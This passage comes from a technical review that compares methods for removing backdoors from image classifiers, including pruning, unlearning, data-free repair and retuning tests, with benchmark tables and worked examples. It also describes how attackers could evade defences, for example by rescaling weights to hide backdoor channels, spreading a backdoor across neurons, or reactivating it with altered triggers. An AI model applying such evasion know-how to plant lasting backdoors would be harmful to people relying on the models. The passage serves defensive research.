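| 5,000 | 17.3% | 10.6% | 11.4% | 85.9% | 85.8% | 86.9% |
| 500 | 20.3% | 16.0% | 10.6% | 83.5% | 81.2% | 85.2% |
| 100 | 23.7% | 78.2% | 11.1% | 79.4% | 74.1% | 83.4% |
| 50 | 12.8% | 95.3% | 12.0% | 72.6% | 63.2% | 78.9% |
| 10 | 36.2% | 95.8% | 9.8% | 61.9% | 59.2% | 75.1% |

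AWM kept ASR near the clean level throughout, but with ten images it lost 13 points of accuracy. On MobileNet and the similarly small ShuffleNet, it lost 13 to 21 points in the one-shot setting. It also failed in some cases, such as on the small VGG network, where ASR for the ℓ₀ pattern stayed between 20% and 46% at every budget from 500 images down to 50.

These results complicate the argument about counting masks. AWM fits about 11 million masks to ten images and still did better than ANP with its 4,810. Chai and Chen's ablation at ten images, averaged over the same five attacks, separates the contributions:

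| Version | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ANP | 36.5% | 60.5% |
| Masks on weights instead of neurons | 12.4% | 66.8% |
| Search for an image perturbation added | 11.8% | 75.7% |
| Penalty on the masks added (full AWM) | 9.8% | 75.1% |

(Their tables disagree on two of ANP's results, so its average here differs slightly from the one above.) Most of the drop in ASR came from masking weights, and the search over images mainly protected accuracy. The number of masks probably matters less than how much harm a wrong mask can do. Each mask starts at 1 and changes only if the few images provide evidence for changing it, and a wrong mask affects one weight instead of a whole channel.

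The defender still has to choose τ. Chai and Chen's default is 1,000 for a 32 × 32 image, while the Trojan watermark has a size of about 115. They recommend values from 50 to 1,000. Larger values lowered clean accuracy, and the ASR sometimes rose again because the perturbation moved too far from the real trigger.

### More images do not always help

Min and colleagues varied the clean set for ULRL from 50 to 5,000 images on CIFAR-10, using variants of ResNet-18 and VGG19. With 50 or 100 images, the low-frequency, WaNet, ISSBA and input-aware backdoors partly survived. Results improved clearly at 250 images, were best at 500 to 1,000, and began to fluctuate from 2,500 on. Min and colleagues suggest that too few images make it hard to find the backdoor neuron. The second phase may also be a cause, because it retrains the whole network and so has the same weakness as fine-tuning.

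The amount of clean data is usually given as a share of the training data, which also hides how many images each class gets. Min and colleagues gave every method 1% of the training data on four datasets. The table shows the average attack success rate (ASR) after repair on their ResNet-18 variant, over eight to twelve attacks per dataset.

| Dataset | Clean images | Images per class | ULRL | ANP | I-BAU |
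|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 50 | 1.23% | 13.96% | 50.33% |
| German traffic signs | about 390 | about 9 | 2.54% | 4.96% | 40.48% |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 5 | 0.00% | 31.39% | 71.96% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1,000 | 5 | 0.00% | 42.02% | 78.59% |

ANP and I-BAU did worst on the two datasets with five images per class, but these datasets also have the most classes, which may have contributed. ULRL's figures benefit from tuning. Min and colleagues set the learning rate to 0.005 and the cosine penalty to 0.7 on CIFAR-10, and set both to 0.001 on the other datasets.

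### Scoring channels without any images

*Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (2022) proposes channel Lipschitz pruning, which needs only the network's weights and no clean data. The method computes a Lipschitz constant for each channel, which is the largest factor by which the channel can magnify a change in its input, and prunes the channels where it is high. The paper finds that this constant correlates strongly with trigger-activated change, the amount by which the trigger changes a channel's activation.

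The correlation arises because if a trigger changes an image by r and a channel's activation by c, the channel's constant must be at least c/r. For an activation change of 2, the constant must be at least 2 if the trigger has size 1, but only at least 0.2 if the trigger has size 10, which would not stand out. The signal should therefore be strongest for small or faint triggers.

Computing the constant exactly is hard in a deep network, but the weights give an upper bound. For channel k in layer l of a plain stack of layers with ReLU activations,

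‖hₖ(x̂) − hₖ(x)‖ ≤ sₖ · S₁ · S₂ ⋯ S₍ₗ₋₁₎ · ‖x̂ − x‖

where sₖ is the most that the channel's own weights can stretch their input and Sᵢ is the same quantity for the whole of layer i. For a single neuron, sₖ is the length of its weight vector, so weights of (3, 4) give 5 and weights of (0.6, 0.8) give 1. All channels in a layer share the factors S₁ to S₍ₗ₋₁₎, so the defender can rank them by sₖ alone. With batch normalisation, sₖ has to include the rescaling that the normalisation applies.

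To turn the ranking into a decision, the defender can flag channels whose score lies more than u standard deviations above the average of their layer. Take a layer with 16 channels and u = 3:

1. If 15 channels score 1 and one scores 3, the mean is 1.125 and the standard deviation 0.48. The cut-off is 2.58, so the defender prunes the channel that scores 3.
2. If 14 channels score 1 and two score 3, the mean is 1.25 and the standard deviation 0.66. The cut-off rises to 3.23, and the defender prunes nothing.

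In a layer like this one, where channels have only two score levels, the rule works only if fewer than a tenth of the channels have the high score. The outlier test in Neural Cleanse has a similar weakness when an attacker targets many classes.

An attacker can also change the scores without changing the network's outputs. For example, the attacker can divide a ReLU channel's weights and bias by 10 and multiply the next layer's weights on that channel by 10. This lowers the channel's score, though it may raise the scores of some channels in the next layer. Attacks that spread the backdoor over many neurons would probably also evade the test, because they leave no channel with an unusually strong response.

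### Fusing a pruned network with the original

Pruning without data can easily remove useful neurons, and the defender has no images for repairing the damage by fine-tuning. *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models* (2024) proposes using the backdoored network itself to recover accuracy. Like TSBD, it first ranks neurons by how much their weights change during unlearning, but it replaces unlearning on clean images with "random unlearning", which needs no data. After pruning, it fuses the pruned network with the original. It uses optimal transport to match the neurons of the two networks with the smallest total difference, then combines the weights of matched neurons.

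The original network still contains the backdoor, so fusion could bring it back. In a plain average, a backdoor neuron with a weight of 4 in the original network and 0 in the pruned one would return with a weight of 2. A useful neuron that the defender had wrongly pruned would also return at half strength. The repair succeeds if the useful neurons are still strong enough for the ordinary task and the backdoor neurons are too weak for the trigger to outweigh an image's true class. The paper reports a low ASR and high clean accuracy against seven attacks on three datasets, and better results than methods that use clean data.

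### Synthetic images

A defender without images can also generate them. One way is to start from random noise and adjust it until the network assigns it to a chosen class with high confidence, then repeat for every class. The defender can use these images in place of the clean set, or use them to train a new network to copy the old one's outputs (distillation).

This is likely to remove the backdoor if the synthetic images don't contain the trigger, because the new network then has little opportunity to learn the backdoor. But some images of the target class may contain something like the trigger, since adding it may be the easiest way to raise the original network's confidence in that class. Neural Cleanse exploits the same shortcut. A new network trained on those images would learn the backdoor too. A penalty that keeps the images close to natural photographs would reduce this risk for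 a bright patch, but less for a faint warp.

### What a defender loses without images

The main problem with having no clean images is that the defender cannot test settings. The stopping rules of RNP and fine-pruning depend on measuring clean accuracy. Without images, the defender has to fix a cut-off such as u in advance and cannot check whether it has ruined the network.

A very small clean set gives only a rough estimate of the repaired network's accuracy. With 50 images, one misclassified image changes accuracy by two points, so RNP's two-point rule would allow only one extra error. Even with 500 images, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Measuring accuracy on images the defender used to fit the masks also overstates how well the repaired network performs.

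### Clean sets that are incomplete or not clean

In these experiments, the clean images came from the same dataset as the test images and had correct labels. A real clean set may, for example, come from a different source or contain wrong labels, and the way each method works suggests what would go wrong.

- Some classes may be missing. If the set has no horses, ANP's clean loss does not rise when a neuron needed only for horses loses its mask, so nothing protects that neuron. This can happen by accident. A random sample of 50 traffic signs would miss about 13 of 43 classes on average, even if all classes were equally common. Chai and Chen state that AWM needs at least one image per class.
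- The images may come from another source, such as photographs from a different camera. Neurons that respond only to the original kind of image would then look idle, and a repair might prune them or let them drift. The measured clean accuracy would describe the wrong images as well.
- The set may contain poisoned examples. If the defender draws 500 images from a source in which 10% are poisoned, about 50 of them carry the trigger. Checking the labels by hand would expose BadNets but not a clean-label attack. Fine-tuning on such a set trains the backdoor further, and in ANP and AWM the term that should protect ordinary accuracy would protect the backdoor too.

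## How do the methods compare when tested alike?

Researchers who propose a repair method usually choose the attacks, settings and rival methods for its tests, so results for one method can differ widely between papers. With 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, ANP left an average ASR of about 1% in Wu and Wang's tests, but about 14% in tests by Li and colleagues and by Min and colleagues, who compared it with their own methods. The tests used different attacks, and the groups probably also differed in how carefully they chose ANP's settings.

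Tests that run many methods under the same conditions are better evidence, but they are not fully independent either. Some of BackdoorBench's creators also invented SAU and the neural polarizer, and some of the researchers behind *SoK*, the survey of 183 defence papers, invented BAN.

### What papers usually test

Abad and colleagues surveyed how papers published between 2018 and 2025 evaluated their defences. Nearly 60% of the defences work on an already trained model, as repair methods do. A typical paper uses three datasets, one to three families of network and one to five attacks, and compares its defence with five or six others.

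The defences were tested on a narrow range of datasets, networks and attacks. More than 73% were tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST (the standard set of handwritten digits), and about 20% on ImageNet-1K, the 1,000-class version of ImageNet. The survey's conclusion gives 73% as the share tested only on the two small datasets, which is hard to reconcile with a typical paper using three. ResNets are the most common networks, and BadNets and Blend are the most common attacks. None of the five most popular attacks or rival defences is newer than 2021, and most of the attacks change the labels.

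Only about 58% of the papers consider an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack to get past it. About 5% report running time. Clean accuracy appears in 48% of the papers at AI conferences and 39% of those at security conferences. Some of these defences only detect backdoors and leave the network unchanged, so the omission matters less for them, but for repair methods, ASR is almost meaningless without clean accuracy.

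### BackdoorBench

The 2024 version of BackdoorBench tests 12 attacks against 16 defences. Wu and colleagues poisoned 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a German traffic-sign dataset and Tiny ImageNet. They used a basic recipe to train a ResNet-18 variant, VGG19, ConvNeXt-tiny (a more recent convolutional network) and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. They report results for 11,492 of the 15,360 combinations in the full grid. Some methods may not fit every network. ANP, for example, uses batch-normalisation layers, which ConvNeXt and ViT-B/16 do not have.

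With the ResNet-18 variant and 5% of the data poisoned, most defences kept clean accuracy close to that of the unrepaired network. Most also removed BadNets backdoors easily. Blend, an equally old attack, resisted most defences on all four datasets, so a paper that tests only BadNets is using an easy test. Most defences did much worse on Tiny ImageNet than on the other three datasets. A shortage of clean images per class cannot fully explain this, because 5% of the training data gives 25 images per class on both Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-100.

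The effect of the poisoning rate on CIFAR-10 depended on the method:

- With fine-tuning, fine-pruning, NAD and Neural Cleanse, ASR after the repair first rose with the poisoning rate and then fell sharply.
- ANP and I-BAU did fairly well at all five rates, except against a few attacks.
- With channel Lipschitz pruning, ASR rose steadily in most cases.

These results suggest that some original papers chose favourable conditions. Zeng and colleagues poisoned 20% of the data in their main I-BAU experiments, twice the highest rate in BackdoorBench. They compared I-BAU with NAD and Neural Cleanse at that rate, which may have made these baselines look better than they would have at 1% or 5%. For ANP, BackdoorBench sets a limit on the loss of clean accuracy, whereas Wu and Wang pruned every neuron with a mask below 0.2. The two rules can stop pruning at different points on the same network.

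Wu and colleagues explain why ASR peaks under the clean-label attack. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the backdoored network already classified 99% of the clean set correctly, so there were few errors to drive changes in the weights during fine-tuning. At 10% it classified only 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed the neurons' activations much more. However, this attack poisons only images of the target class, and 10% of CIFAR-10 is an entire class. The network would then have seen no unaltered image of the target class in training, which could account for most of its errors on the clean set. Fine-tuning would teach it to recognize that class without the trigger. This benefit does not exist when the attacker poisons other classes and changes their labels.

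Their example for ANP has the same limitation. Against SIG, another attack that alters only training images from the target class, ANP pruned 328 neurons at 5% and 466 at 10%, and the triggered images stopped clustering together in the network's features only at 10%.

*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* separately compares 12 attacks and 17 defences. Defences that examine or change the weights easily defeated even attacks designed for stealth. Grond, the paper's own attack, spreads the backdoor over many neurons and withstood these defences better than the 12 others. Pruning and fine-tuning may therefore perform well partly because attackers have not yet tried to evade them.

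### Default settings on harder data

Abad and colleagues ran 15 defences with the default settings from the official code. They used MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, four networks, and poisoning rates of 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%. The attacks were BadNets, Blend, WaNet, Narcissus and AdvDoor, whose trigger is a universal adversarial perturbation. The successful runs took more than 170 days of computing. The repair methods included NAD and I-BAU but not ANP, and they used Neural Cleanse only as a detector.

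The table shows their averages on CIFAR-100 over attacks and networks.

| Measure after repair | No backdoor | 0.5% poisoned | 1% | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, NAD | – | 32.0% | 33.2% | 20.5% | 25.0% |
| ASR, I-BAU | – | 24.6% | 24.6% | 25.9% | 26.2% |
| Clean accuracy, NAD | 68.3% | 65.1% | 64.5% | 61.8% | 62.1% |
| Clean accuracy, I-BAU | 39.6% | 39.4% | 40.2% | 38.6% | 38.2% |

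Without a backdoor or a defence, the four networks averaged about 80% clean accuracy. I-BAU therefore lowered accuracy by about 40 points even when there was nothing to repair, while in the original CIFAR-10 experiments the loss was usually less than three points. NAD lowered accuracy less, but its ASR was higher at the two lowest poisoning rates, which fits BackdoorBench's finding that fine-tuning methods work less well when the attacker poisons less of the data.

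The ASR figures make the defences look more effective than they are, because some of the attacks were weak to begin with. Before any defence, WaNet's ASR on CIFAR-100 averaged only 43% over the four networks, and Blend's averaged 59%.

On ImageNet-1K, I-BAU reduced clean accuracy to between 1% and 2%, and NAD reduced it to 0.1%, the level of guessing among 1,000 classes. Their ASRs, at most 4.4% for I-BAU and between 42.9% and 50% for NAD, are meaningless at such low accuracy. NAD's values would arise if the repaired network gave every image the same answer, and that answer was the target class in about half of the runs. Metasift was the only defence that combined high clean accuracy with a low ASR on ImageNet-1K. It picks out a clean subset of the poisoned training data, so it is no use to someone who has only the model.

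Abad and colleagues also measured how much each defence's ASR varied between datasets, and I-BAU was among the most consistent. But its ASR on ImageNet-1K was low because the network no longer worked, so its consistency doesn't count in its favour.

Chance also affects the results. In ten repeated runs of the BadNets test on CIFAR-100 with 0.5% of the data poisoned, clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but ASR fluctuated strongly for more than half of them. A small difference in ASR between two methods is therefore weak evidence that one is better if each was run only once.

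Transformers have received less testing than convolutional networks. On MNIST, many defences preserved clean accuracy on the convolutional networks but reduced it considerably on ViT-B/16, which was also the hardest network for many of them on CIFAR-100. In their own tests, Yang and colleagues report better results for their method on transformers and on images up to ImageNet size. These results include three attacks whose backdoor depends on someone later compressing the model, by pruning it or storing its weights at lower precision.

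### Running times

Wu and Wang report that ANP took 241.5 seconds, about 2.6 times the 93.8 seconds they report for fine-tuning. The ANP time is also about 33 times the 7.35 seconds that Zeng and colleagues report for I-BAU, but Zeng and colleagues used a smaller network and stopped timing once ASR fell below 20%.

Both groups also timed fine-pruning, which took 1,427.1 seconds in Wu and Wang's study and 45 seconds on CIFAR-10 in the other, a ratio of about 32. Differences in the studies' conditions can therefore produce a gap as large as the apparent one between ANP and I-BAU. Scaling the times by this ratio would not correct for those differences, since a faster machine or a smaller network does not speed up every method equally.

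A fair comparison should use the same hardware, network and stopping rule for every method, and should include networks without a backdoor. Abad and colleagues found that some defences ran faster on networks without a backdoor and others ran more slowly. Three of the defences they tested, none of which is described here, did not finish within ten hours in some settings.

### Choosing settings without seeing the backdoor

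A defender cannot measure the attack success rate (ASR), so Wu and Wang suggest planting a backdoor and tuning the settings on it. This works only if the same settings also suit the attacker's backdoor.

Wu and colleagues varied one important setting for each defence on CIFAR-10, with BadNets and Blend as the attacks. Clean accuracy fell severely when NAD pulled the network strongly towards its teacher, but the Blend backdoor survived when the pull was weak. A defender who tuned NAD on BadNets might choose a weak pull to protect accuracy and unknowingly leave a Blend backdoor in place.

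The pruning methods, including ANP and channel Lipschitz pruning, were also very sensitive, in both ASR and clean accuracy. I-BAU was not.

The master's thesis *Evaluating Backdoor Unlearning* (Aramandla, 2024) reports the opposite for I-BAU. It tests a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with four attacks, poisoning rates of 1% and 10%, and 100 to 3,000 clean images. ANP and NAD worked well even with few clean images, but I-BAU was highly unstable, and small changes to its settings often made the gradients explode. Aramandla recorded most of these failures as zero clean accuracy and 100% ASR without much further tuning, because the aim was to see how the methods behave, not to get the best result from each.

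Both findings can be correct. Wu and colleagues varied a single setting, while Aramandla adjusted both the number of optimisation steps and the share of each batch that receives the perturbation. Aramandla also used a separate implementation and sometimes had very little clean data. The 100% ASR in the thesis also comes from a broken network, so it is not evidence that the backdoor survived.

The two kinds of sensitivity carry different risks. If I-BAU's training explodes, the defender can see clean accuracy collapse and try again, but clean accuracy stays high when ANP prunes too little, so the defender can't detect the failure that way.

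Abad and colleagues acknowledge that default settings probably made several defences look worse than they could be. Researchers often choose the defaults on small images, and the effect of some settings depends on image size. I-BAU's perturbation limit of 10 allows a change of 0.18 per value when spread over a CIFAR-10 image, but only 0.026 over a 224 × 224 colour image. This tighter limit would weaken the search for triggers, although it does not explain the loss of accuracy on ImageNet-1K.

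### The methods side by side

Except where noted, the table gives the amount of clean data used in the main experiments of the paper that introduced each method. For RNP, SAU, AWM and BI-BAU, the failure listed also comes from that paper, so other researchers may find worse ones.

| Method | Clean data | Assumption about the backdoor | Typical failure | Evidence for the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
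| Fine-tuning | 5% of training data is common | Ordinary training overwrites it | Blend often survives | Xu and colleagues |
| NAD | 5% of training data | A fine-tuned copy pays less attention to the trigger | Accuracy collapses on ImageNet-1K | Abad and colleagues |
| Neural Cleanse | 10% of training data | A small fixed patch leads to one of a few target classes | All-to-all and image-specific triggers | *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* |
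| FeatureRE | Ten images per class | The trigger produces nearly the same features in every image | All-to-all backdoors | *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* |
| Fine-pruning | A small clean set | Its neurons are silent on clean images | Backdoors that share neurons with the ordinary task | Zhang and colleagues |
| ANP | 1% of training data | It depends on a few sensitive neurons | Result depends heavily on the pruning cut-off | Wu and colleagues |
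| RNP | 1% of training data | Its neurons stand out after clean unlearning | Large loss of accuracy at low poisoning rates | Li and colleagues |
| Channel Lipschitz pruning | None | Its channels strongly magnify small changes | ASR rises with the poisoning rate | Wu and colleagues |
| I-BAU | 5,000 images | One added pattern works on nearly all images | Unstable training; large loss of accuracy with many classes | Aramandla; Abad and colleagues |
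| SAU | 5% of training data | The trigger stays within a size limit | WaNet on Tiny ImageNet | Wei and colleagues |
| AWM | One image per class at the least | One added pattern works on nearly all images | Loses 13 points of accuracy with ten images | Chai and Chen |
| BI-BAU | 5% of training data | Its features differ from ordinary ones | Large loss of accuracy on clean-label attacks | Zhu and colleagues |

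## Is the backdoor removed or only suppressed?

Researchers compare repair methods mainly by attack success rate (ASR), but a low ASR does not show that the backdoor is gone. The repair may only have made it too weak to change the network's answer.

For example, suppose the network scores "cat" 6 points above "airplane" on pictures of cats, and the attacker's trigger adds 10 points to the "airplane" score.

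1. The backdoored network answers "airplane" when the trigger is present, because 10 is more than 6.
2. A repair lowers the trigger's contribution to 5. The network now answers "cat", and ASR is 0%.
3. In a clean network the trigger contributes nothing, and ASR is also 0%.
4. If further training on poisoned images adds 0.5 points per step, the trigger works again after 3 steps in the repaired network, but only after 13 in the clean one.

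Researchers have looked for remnants of a backdoor by briefly retraining purified networks, comparing their activations with those of the backdoored network, and trying slightly changed triggers.

### Retraining on a few poisoned images

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that developed ULRL, measured how fast the backdoor returns in a paper titled *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. Their retuning test on CIFAR-10 trains a purified network for five passes over 1,000 images, only a few of which carry the trigger and the target label: one for Blend, two for the clean-label attack, five for BadNets and ten for ISSBA. With 5% of the data poisoned, the original training set held 2,500 such images, so the test uses less than 1% of them.

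The test should use only a few poisoned images, because enough of them will teach any network the backdoor. Min and colleagues found that ten BadNets images considerably raised the attack success rate of a clean network, so the test needs a clean network as a control.

Their second reference is exact purification, which is unlearning with the attacker's real trigger. They stamped the trigger on 10% of the clean images and trained the backdoored network for 20 passes. The table shows the ASR for a ResNet-18. FT-SAM fine-tunes the network so that the loss stays low even after a small harmful shift of the weights. Feature shift tuning (FST) gives the final layer new random weights before fine-tuning, much as ULRL does for flagged neurons.

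| Network | Average ASR before retuning | BadNets after | Blend after | ISSBA after | Clean-label after | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.7% | 0.20% | 8.12% | 1.26% | 1.33% | 2.7% |
| Exact purification | 1.3% | 1.08% | 4.93% | 2.47% | 0.41% | 2.2% |
| ANP | 1.5% | 100% | 54.93% | 82.74% | 97.92% | 83.9% |
| I-BAU | 2.9% | 100% | 100% | 93.99% | 99.29% | 98.3% |
| FT-SAM | 3.0% | 100% | 78.93% | 72.20% | 97.91% | 87.3% |
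| FST | 0.7% | 100% | 99.87% | 85.53% | 90.36% | 93.9% |
| BTI-DBF | 1.5% | 100% | 99.80% | 68.57% | 99.97% | 92.1% |

Before retuning, the purified networks' ASRs were close to the clean network's. Afterwards they were at least 46 points higher for every attack, and all five reached 100% for BadNets. Min and colleagues report that, across all their settings, the test restored about 82% of ASR after ANP and 85% after FST. Neither result comes from careless use of the method, since four of the five researchers had developed FST themselves, and the team chose ANP's pruning threshold by looking at ASR, which favours ANP.

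BTI-DBF provides more evidence on mismatched triggers. Like exact purification, it trains on triggered images with correct labels, but it has to reconstruct the trigger. Its reconstruction was good enough to stop the original trigger from working, but not to prevent the backdoor from returning.

The backdoor did not return in every case. With 1% of the data poisoned, the Blend attack's success rate stayed at 0.82% after ANP. On a ResNet-50, retuning after I-BAU restored success rates of only 17.94% for BadNets and 23.73% for the clean-label attack.

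The controls also leave some doubt. The clean network was never repaired, and pruning or fine-tuning might itself make a network learn a new trigger faster. Exact purification is partial evidence against this, because that network also went through 20 passes of fine-tuning and still resisted. But those passes trained it to answer correctly under the same trigger that is used in the test, so some of its resistance may reflect that training rather than how much of the backdoor remains.

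### The 2026 retuning results

In the BI-BAU experiments, Zhu and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and ten attacks. Two of these, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, keep triggered images from forming a separate group in the network's features. Clean accuracy before repair averaged 90.32% over the ten attacks.

| Repair | Clean accuracy | ASR after repair | ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
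| Exact purification | 87.35% | 0.44% | 10.04% |
| BI-BAU, target unknown | 84.18% | 3.91% | 12.48% |
| BI-BAU, target known | 83.57% | 3.97% | 16.74% |
| PAM | 83.14% | 12.86% | 45.18% |
| ANP | 86.34% | 17.07% | 51.35% |
| RNP | 84.59% | 27.22% | 52.98% |
| BTI-DBF | 85.91% | 25.49% | 68.33% |
| SAU | 84.42% | 10.83% | 77.73% |

PAM is a method by Min and colleagues, explained below. Some repairs in the table had failed before retuning. RNP, for example, left the Narcissus backdoor at 99.48%. The increase after retuning is therefore more informative than the final figure. It is about 9 points for BI-BAU and 10 for exact purification, but 67 for SAU.

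BI-BAU and exact purification have similar average ASRs, but they did well on different attacks. Exact purification had the lower ASR after retuning on eight of the ten, including SIG (0%, compared with 33.77% for BI-BAU) and Narcissus (2.60%, compared with 20.92%). The averages are close mainly because exact purification did badly on Refool, at 70.80%, and ISSBA, at 26.10%. On a vision transformer, BI-BAU with the target unknown averaged 19.30% after retuning, and its ASR on BadNets rose from 3.30% to 54.98%.

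Zhu and colleagues write that clean networks resist the same test, but their comparison of repairs does not include a clean network's result for each attack. This makes it hard to say how much of the 33.77% for SIG comes from a remnant of the backdoor.

The two studies also report different results for ANP. After retuning, the attack success rate for BadNets was 100% in the tests by Min and colleagues and 3.60% in the later ones. Heavier pruning may have removed more of the backdoor in the later tests, where ANP lowered clean accuracy by almost 4 points, compared with 0.3 points in the earlier ones. If so, a defender who prunes as little as possible to protect accuracy is more likely to leave a backdoor that returns.

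### Comparing activations

Retuning changes the network, so it shows what the network can easily become. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, instead measure the purified network as it is. (Zhu and Wu had also helped to develop the neural polarizer.) Their backdoor existence coefficient compares three networks: the backdoored one, its purified version and a clean one. The calculation has three steps:

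1. In each layer of the backdoored network, pick the neurons with the largest trigger-activated change. Record the activations of these neurons on triggered images, and do the same for the neurons in the same positions in the other two networks.
2. Measure how similar the activations of each pair of networks are, using centred kernel alignment. This measure is high if images that produce similar activations in one network also do so in the other, and it is 1 when a network is compared with itself.
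3. Rescale the similarity in each layer so that the clean network scores 0 and the backdoored one scores 1, then average over the N layers:

ρ = (1/N) Σₗ (Sₗ(purified, backdoored) − Sₗ(clean, backdoored)) / (1 − Sₗ(clean, backdoored))

Here Sₗ is the similarity in layer l. A network with three layers might give these values:

| Layer | Purified and backdoored | Clean and backdoored | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
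| 1 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.06 / 0.60 = 0.1 |

The coefficient is the average, 0.5. Zhu and colleagues give its range as 0 to 1, but the BI-BAU group notes that it can be negative. This happens when a purified network resembles the backdoored one less than the clean network does. If the first value in layer 3 were 0.34, that layer would score −0.1.

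Zhu and colleagues plot the coefficients but do not list their values. They tested six repairs and report that the coefficient stayed high even where ASR was close to zero. It was relatively low after SAU, FT-SAM and I-BAU, and notably high after FST. They suggest that the first three of these resemble adversarial training, which changes the activations, while FST mostly cuts the connection between the activations and the output by replacing the final layer.

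### Do similar activations prove a working backdoor?

A high coefficient shows that the purified network still responds to the trigger much as the backdoored network does. The trigger can still fail, because this response may have little effect on later layers. The example above has a coefficient of 0.5, yet its last layer differs from the backdoored network's almost as much as a clean network's does.

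The similarity measure also ignores overall scale. If a repair shrank all the selected activations in a layer to a tenth of their size, the similarity would still be 1, even though the signal reaching the next layer would be ten times weaker.

Using a separately trained clean network as the zero point may also raise the coefficient. A purified network is the backdoored network after a short repair, so most of its neurons still do the same ordinary work. A clean network trained separately need not use, say, channel 40 for the same purpose. The purified network would therefore look more similar to the backdoored one than the clean network does, even if nothing of the backdoor were left. The coefficient of an exactly purified network would show how large this effect is, but the six repairs do not include one.

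For most attacks, Zhu and colleagues found that the coefficient after each repair correlated strongly with the success of altered triggers on the same network, which is some evidence that the coefficient measures something useful. But each correlation is imprecise because it comes from only six repairs. A repair that changes the whole network more could also lower both the coefficient and the triggers' success without specifically removing the backdoor.

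The coefficient does not predict the retuning results well. I-BAU had a relatively low coefficient, but in the tests by Min and colleagues, backdoors returned more fully after I-BAU than after any other repair. SAU also had a low coefficient, and its ASR rose by 67 points in the BI-BAU tests. This comparison is rough because the studies used different networks and poisoning rates, but it shows that a backdoor can return even when the coefficient is low.

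### Slightly altered triggers

A small change to the attacker's trigger can make it work again on a purified network. On CIFAR-10, averaged over seven attacks, the original triggers succeeded on 2.09% of images after SAU and 2.40% after FST, while altered versions succeeded on 91.48% and 96.49%. I-BAU was the most resistant of the six repairs, but altered triggers still succeeded on 84.77% of images. Its average was lower largely because altered input-aware triggers succeeded on only 21.78%.

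Because small changes can also fool networks without a backdoor, Zhu and colleagues tried the altered triggers on clean networks as well:

| Network and dataset | Success on clean networks | Success on purified networks |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 variant, CIFAR-10 | 85.00% | 93.92% |
| ResNet-18 variant, Tiny ImageNet | 39.76% | 71.04% |
| ResNet-18 variant, German traffic signs | 53.33% | 67.14% |
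| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 68.80% | 85.15% |
| Average | 61.72% | 79.31% |

Purified networks were easier to fool than the controls in all four settings, by 17.6 points on average, but the difference was large only on Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, most of the successful attacks would have worked without any backdoor. The success rate also depends on how much change the test allows. It approached 100% after every repair when the limit was large enough, so success rates mean little without comparison to the controls.

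Min and colleagues ran a similar test and found a clearer difference between purified and clean networks. Altered triggers raised ASR on purified networks by 66.13 points on average and had little effect on clean networks. The small effect on clean networks is partly due to the test's design. The first version also fooled clean networks, so they restricted the search to alterations that do not fool an exactly purified network. The test therefore shows that purified and clean networks respond differently to some altered triggers, but not how often an alteration would succeed only because of the backdoor.

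### The path back to the backdoored network

Min and colleagues explain the return of the backdoor by the position of the purified network's weights. They mix the weights of the backdoored network, W₀, with those of the purified one, W₁:

W(t) = (1 − t)·W₀ + t·W₁

The line between the backdoored network (t = 0) and the purified one (t = 1) is called the backdoor-connected path. For each value of t in between, the trigger's failure rate is measured as 1 minus the attack success rate (ASR).

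For most repairs, the attack success rate (ASR) rose above 20% once t, the repaired network's share of the mixture, fell below 0.5. After exact purification, ASR was still at most 2% at that point and stayed low until t fell below 0.2. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed as t varied. The proposed explanation is that ordinary repairs stop as soon as the trigger fails, which leaves the network close to weights with a working backdoor, so a little retraining restores the backdoor.

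Min and colleagues also conclude that the backdoored and purified networks lie in separate low-loss regions, because the trigger's failure rate rises steeply between them. This conclusion is weaker, because the failure rate is near 0% at one end and near 100% at the other, so it has to rise somewhere, and only the position of the rise distinguishes the repairs.

The first example in this section shows how to read that position, assuming the trigger's contribution changes linearly from 10 points at t = 0.

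- If the repair lowers the contribution to 5, the trigger works again below t = 0.8, where the contribution exceeds 6.
- If the repair lowers it to 0, as in a clean network, the trigger works again below t = 0.4.
- For the trigger to fail until t = 0.2, the repair would have to lower it to −10, so that the trigger pushes the answer away from "airplane".

Real networks are not linear, so the numbers are only an illustration, but they suggest that exact purification may teach the network to resist the trigger as well as removing the backdoor. Retuning also need not follow a straight line, so the straight-line path is at best an indirect measure of how easily the backdoor can return.

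### Path-Aware Minimization

Path-Aware Minimization (PAM) tries to move the network further along this path without the real trigger. It uses images with triggers reconstructed by BTI-DBF, labelled correctly, together with the clean set. Starting from the backdoored weights W₀, it repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch from the combined images.
2. Compute the direction from the current weights W back to the backdoored ones, d = W₀ − W.
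3. Take a step of length ρ in that direction, which gives the temporary weights W + ρ·d/‖d‖.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss at the temporary weights.
5. Apply that gradient to the current weights W, and discard the temporary ones.

The network may already answer correctly on triggered images at its current weights, so ordinary training would have little left to correct. The backdoor is stronger at the temporary weights, so the loss and its gradient are larger. In the example, a contribution of 5 leaves "cat" ahead by 1 point. If the step back raises the contribution to 7, "airplane" leads by 1 point. With only these two classes, the gradient with respect to the contribution is about 2.7 times as large. Training continues until the network also answers correctly on triggered images after the step back.

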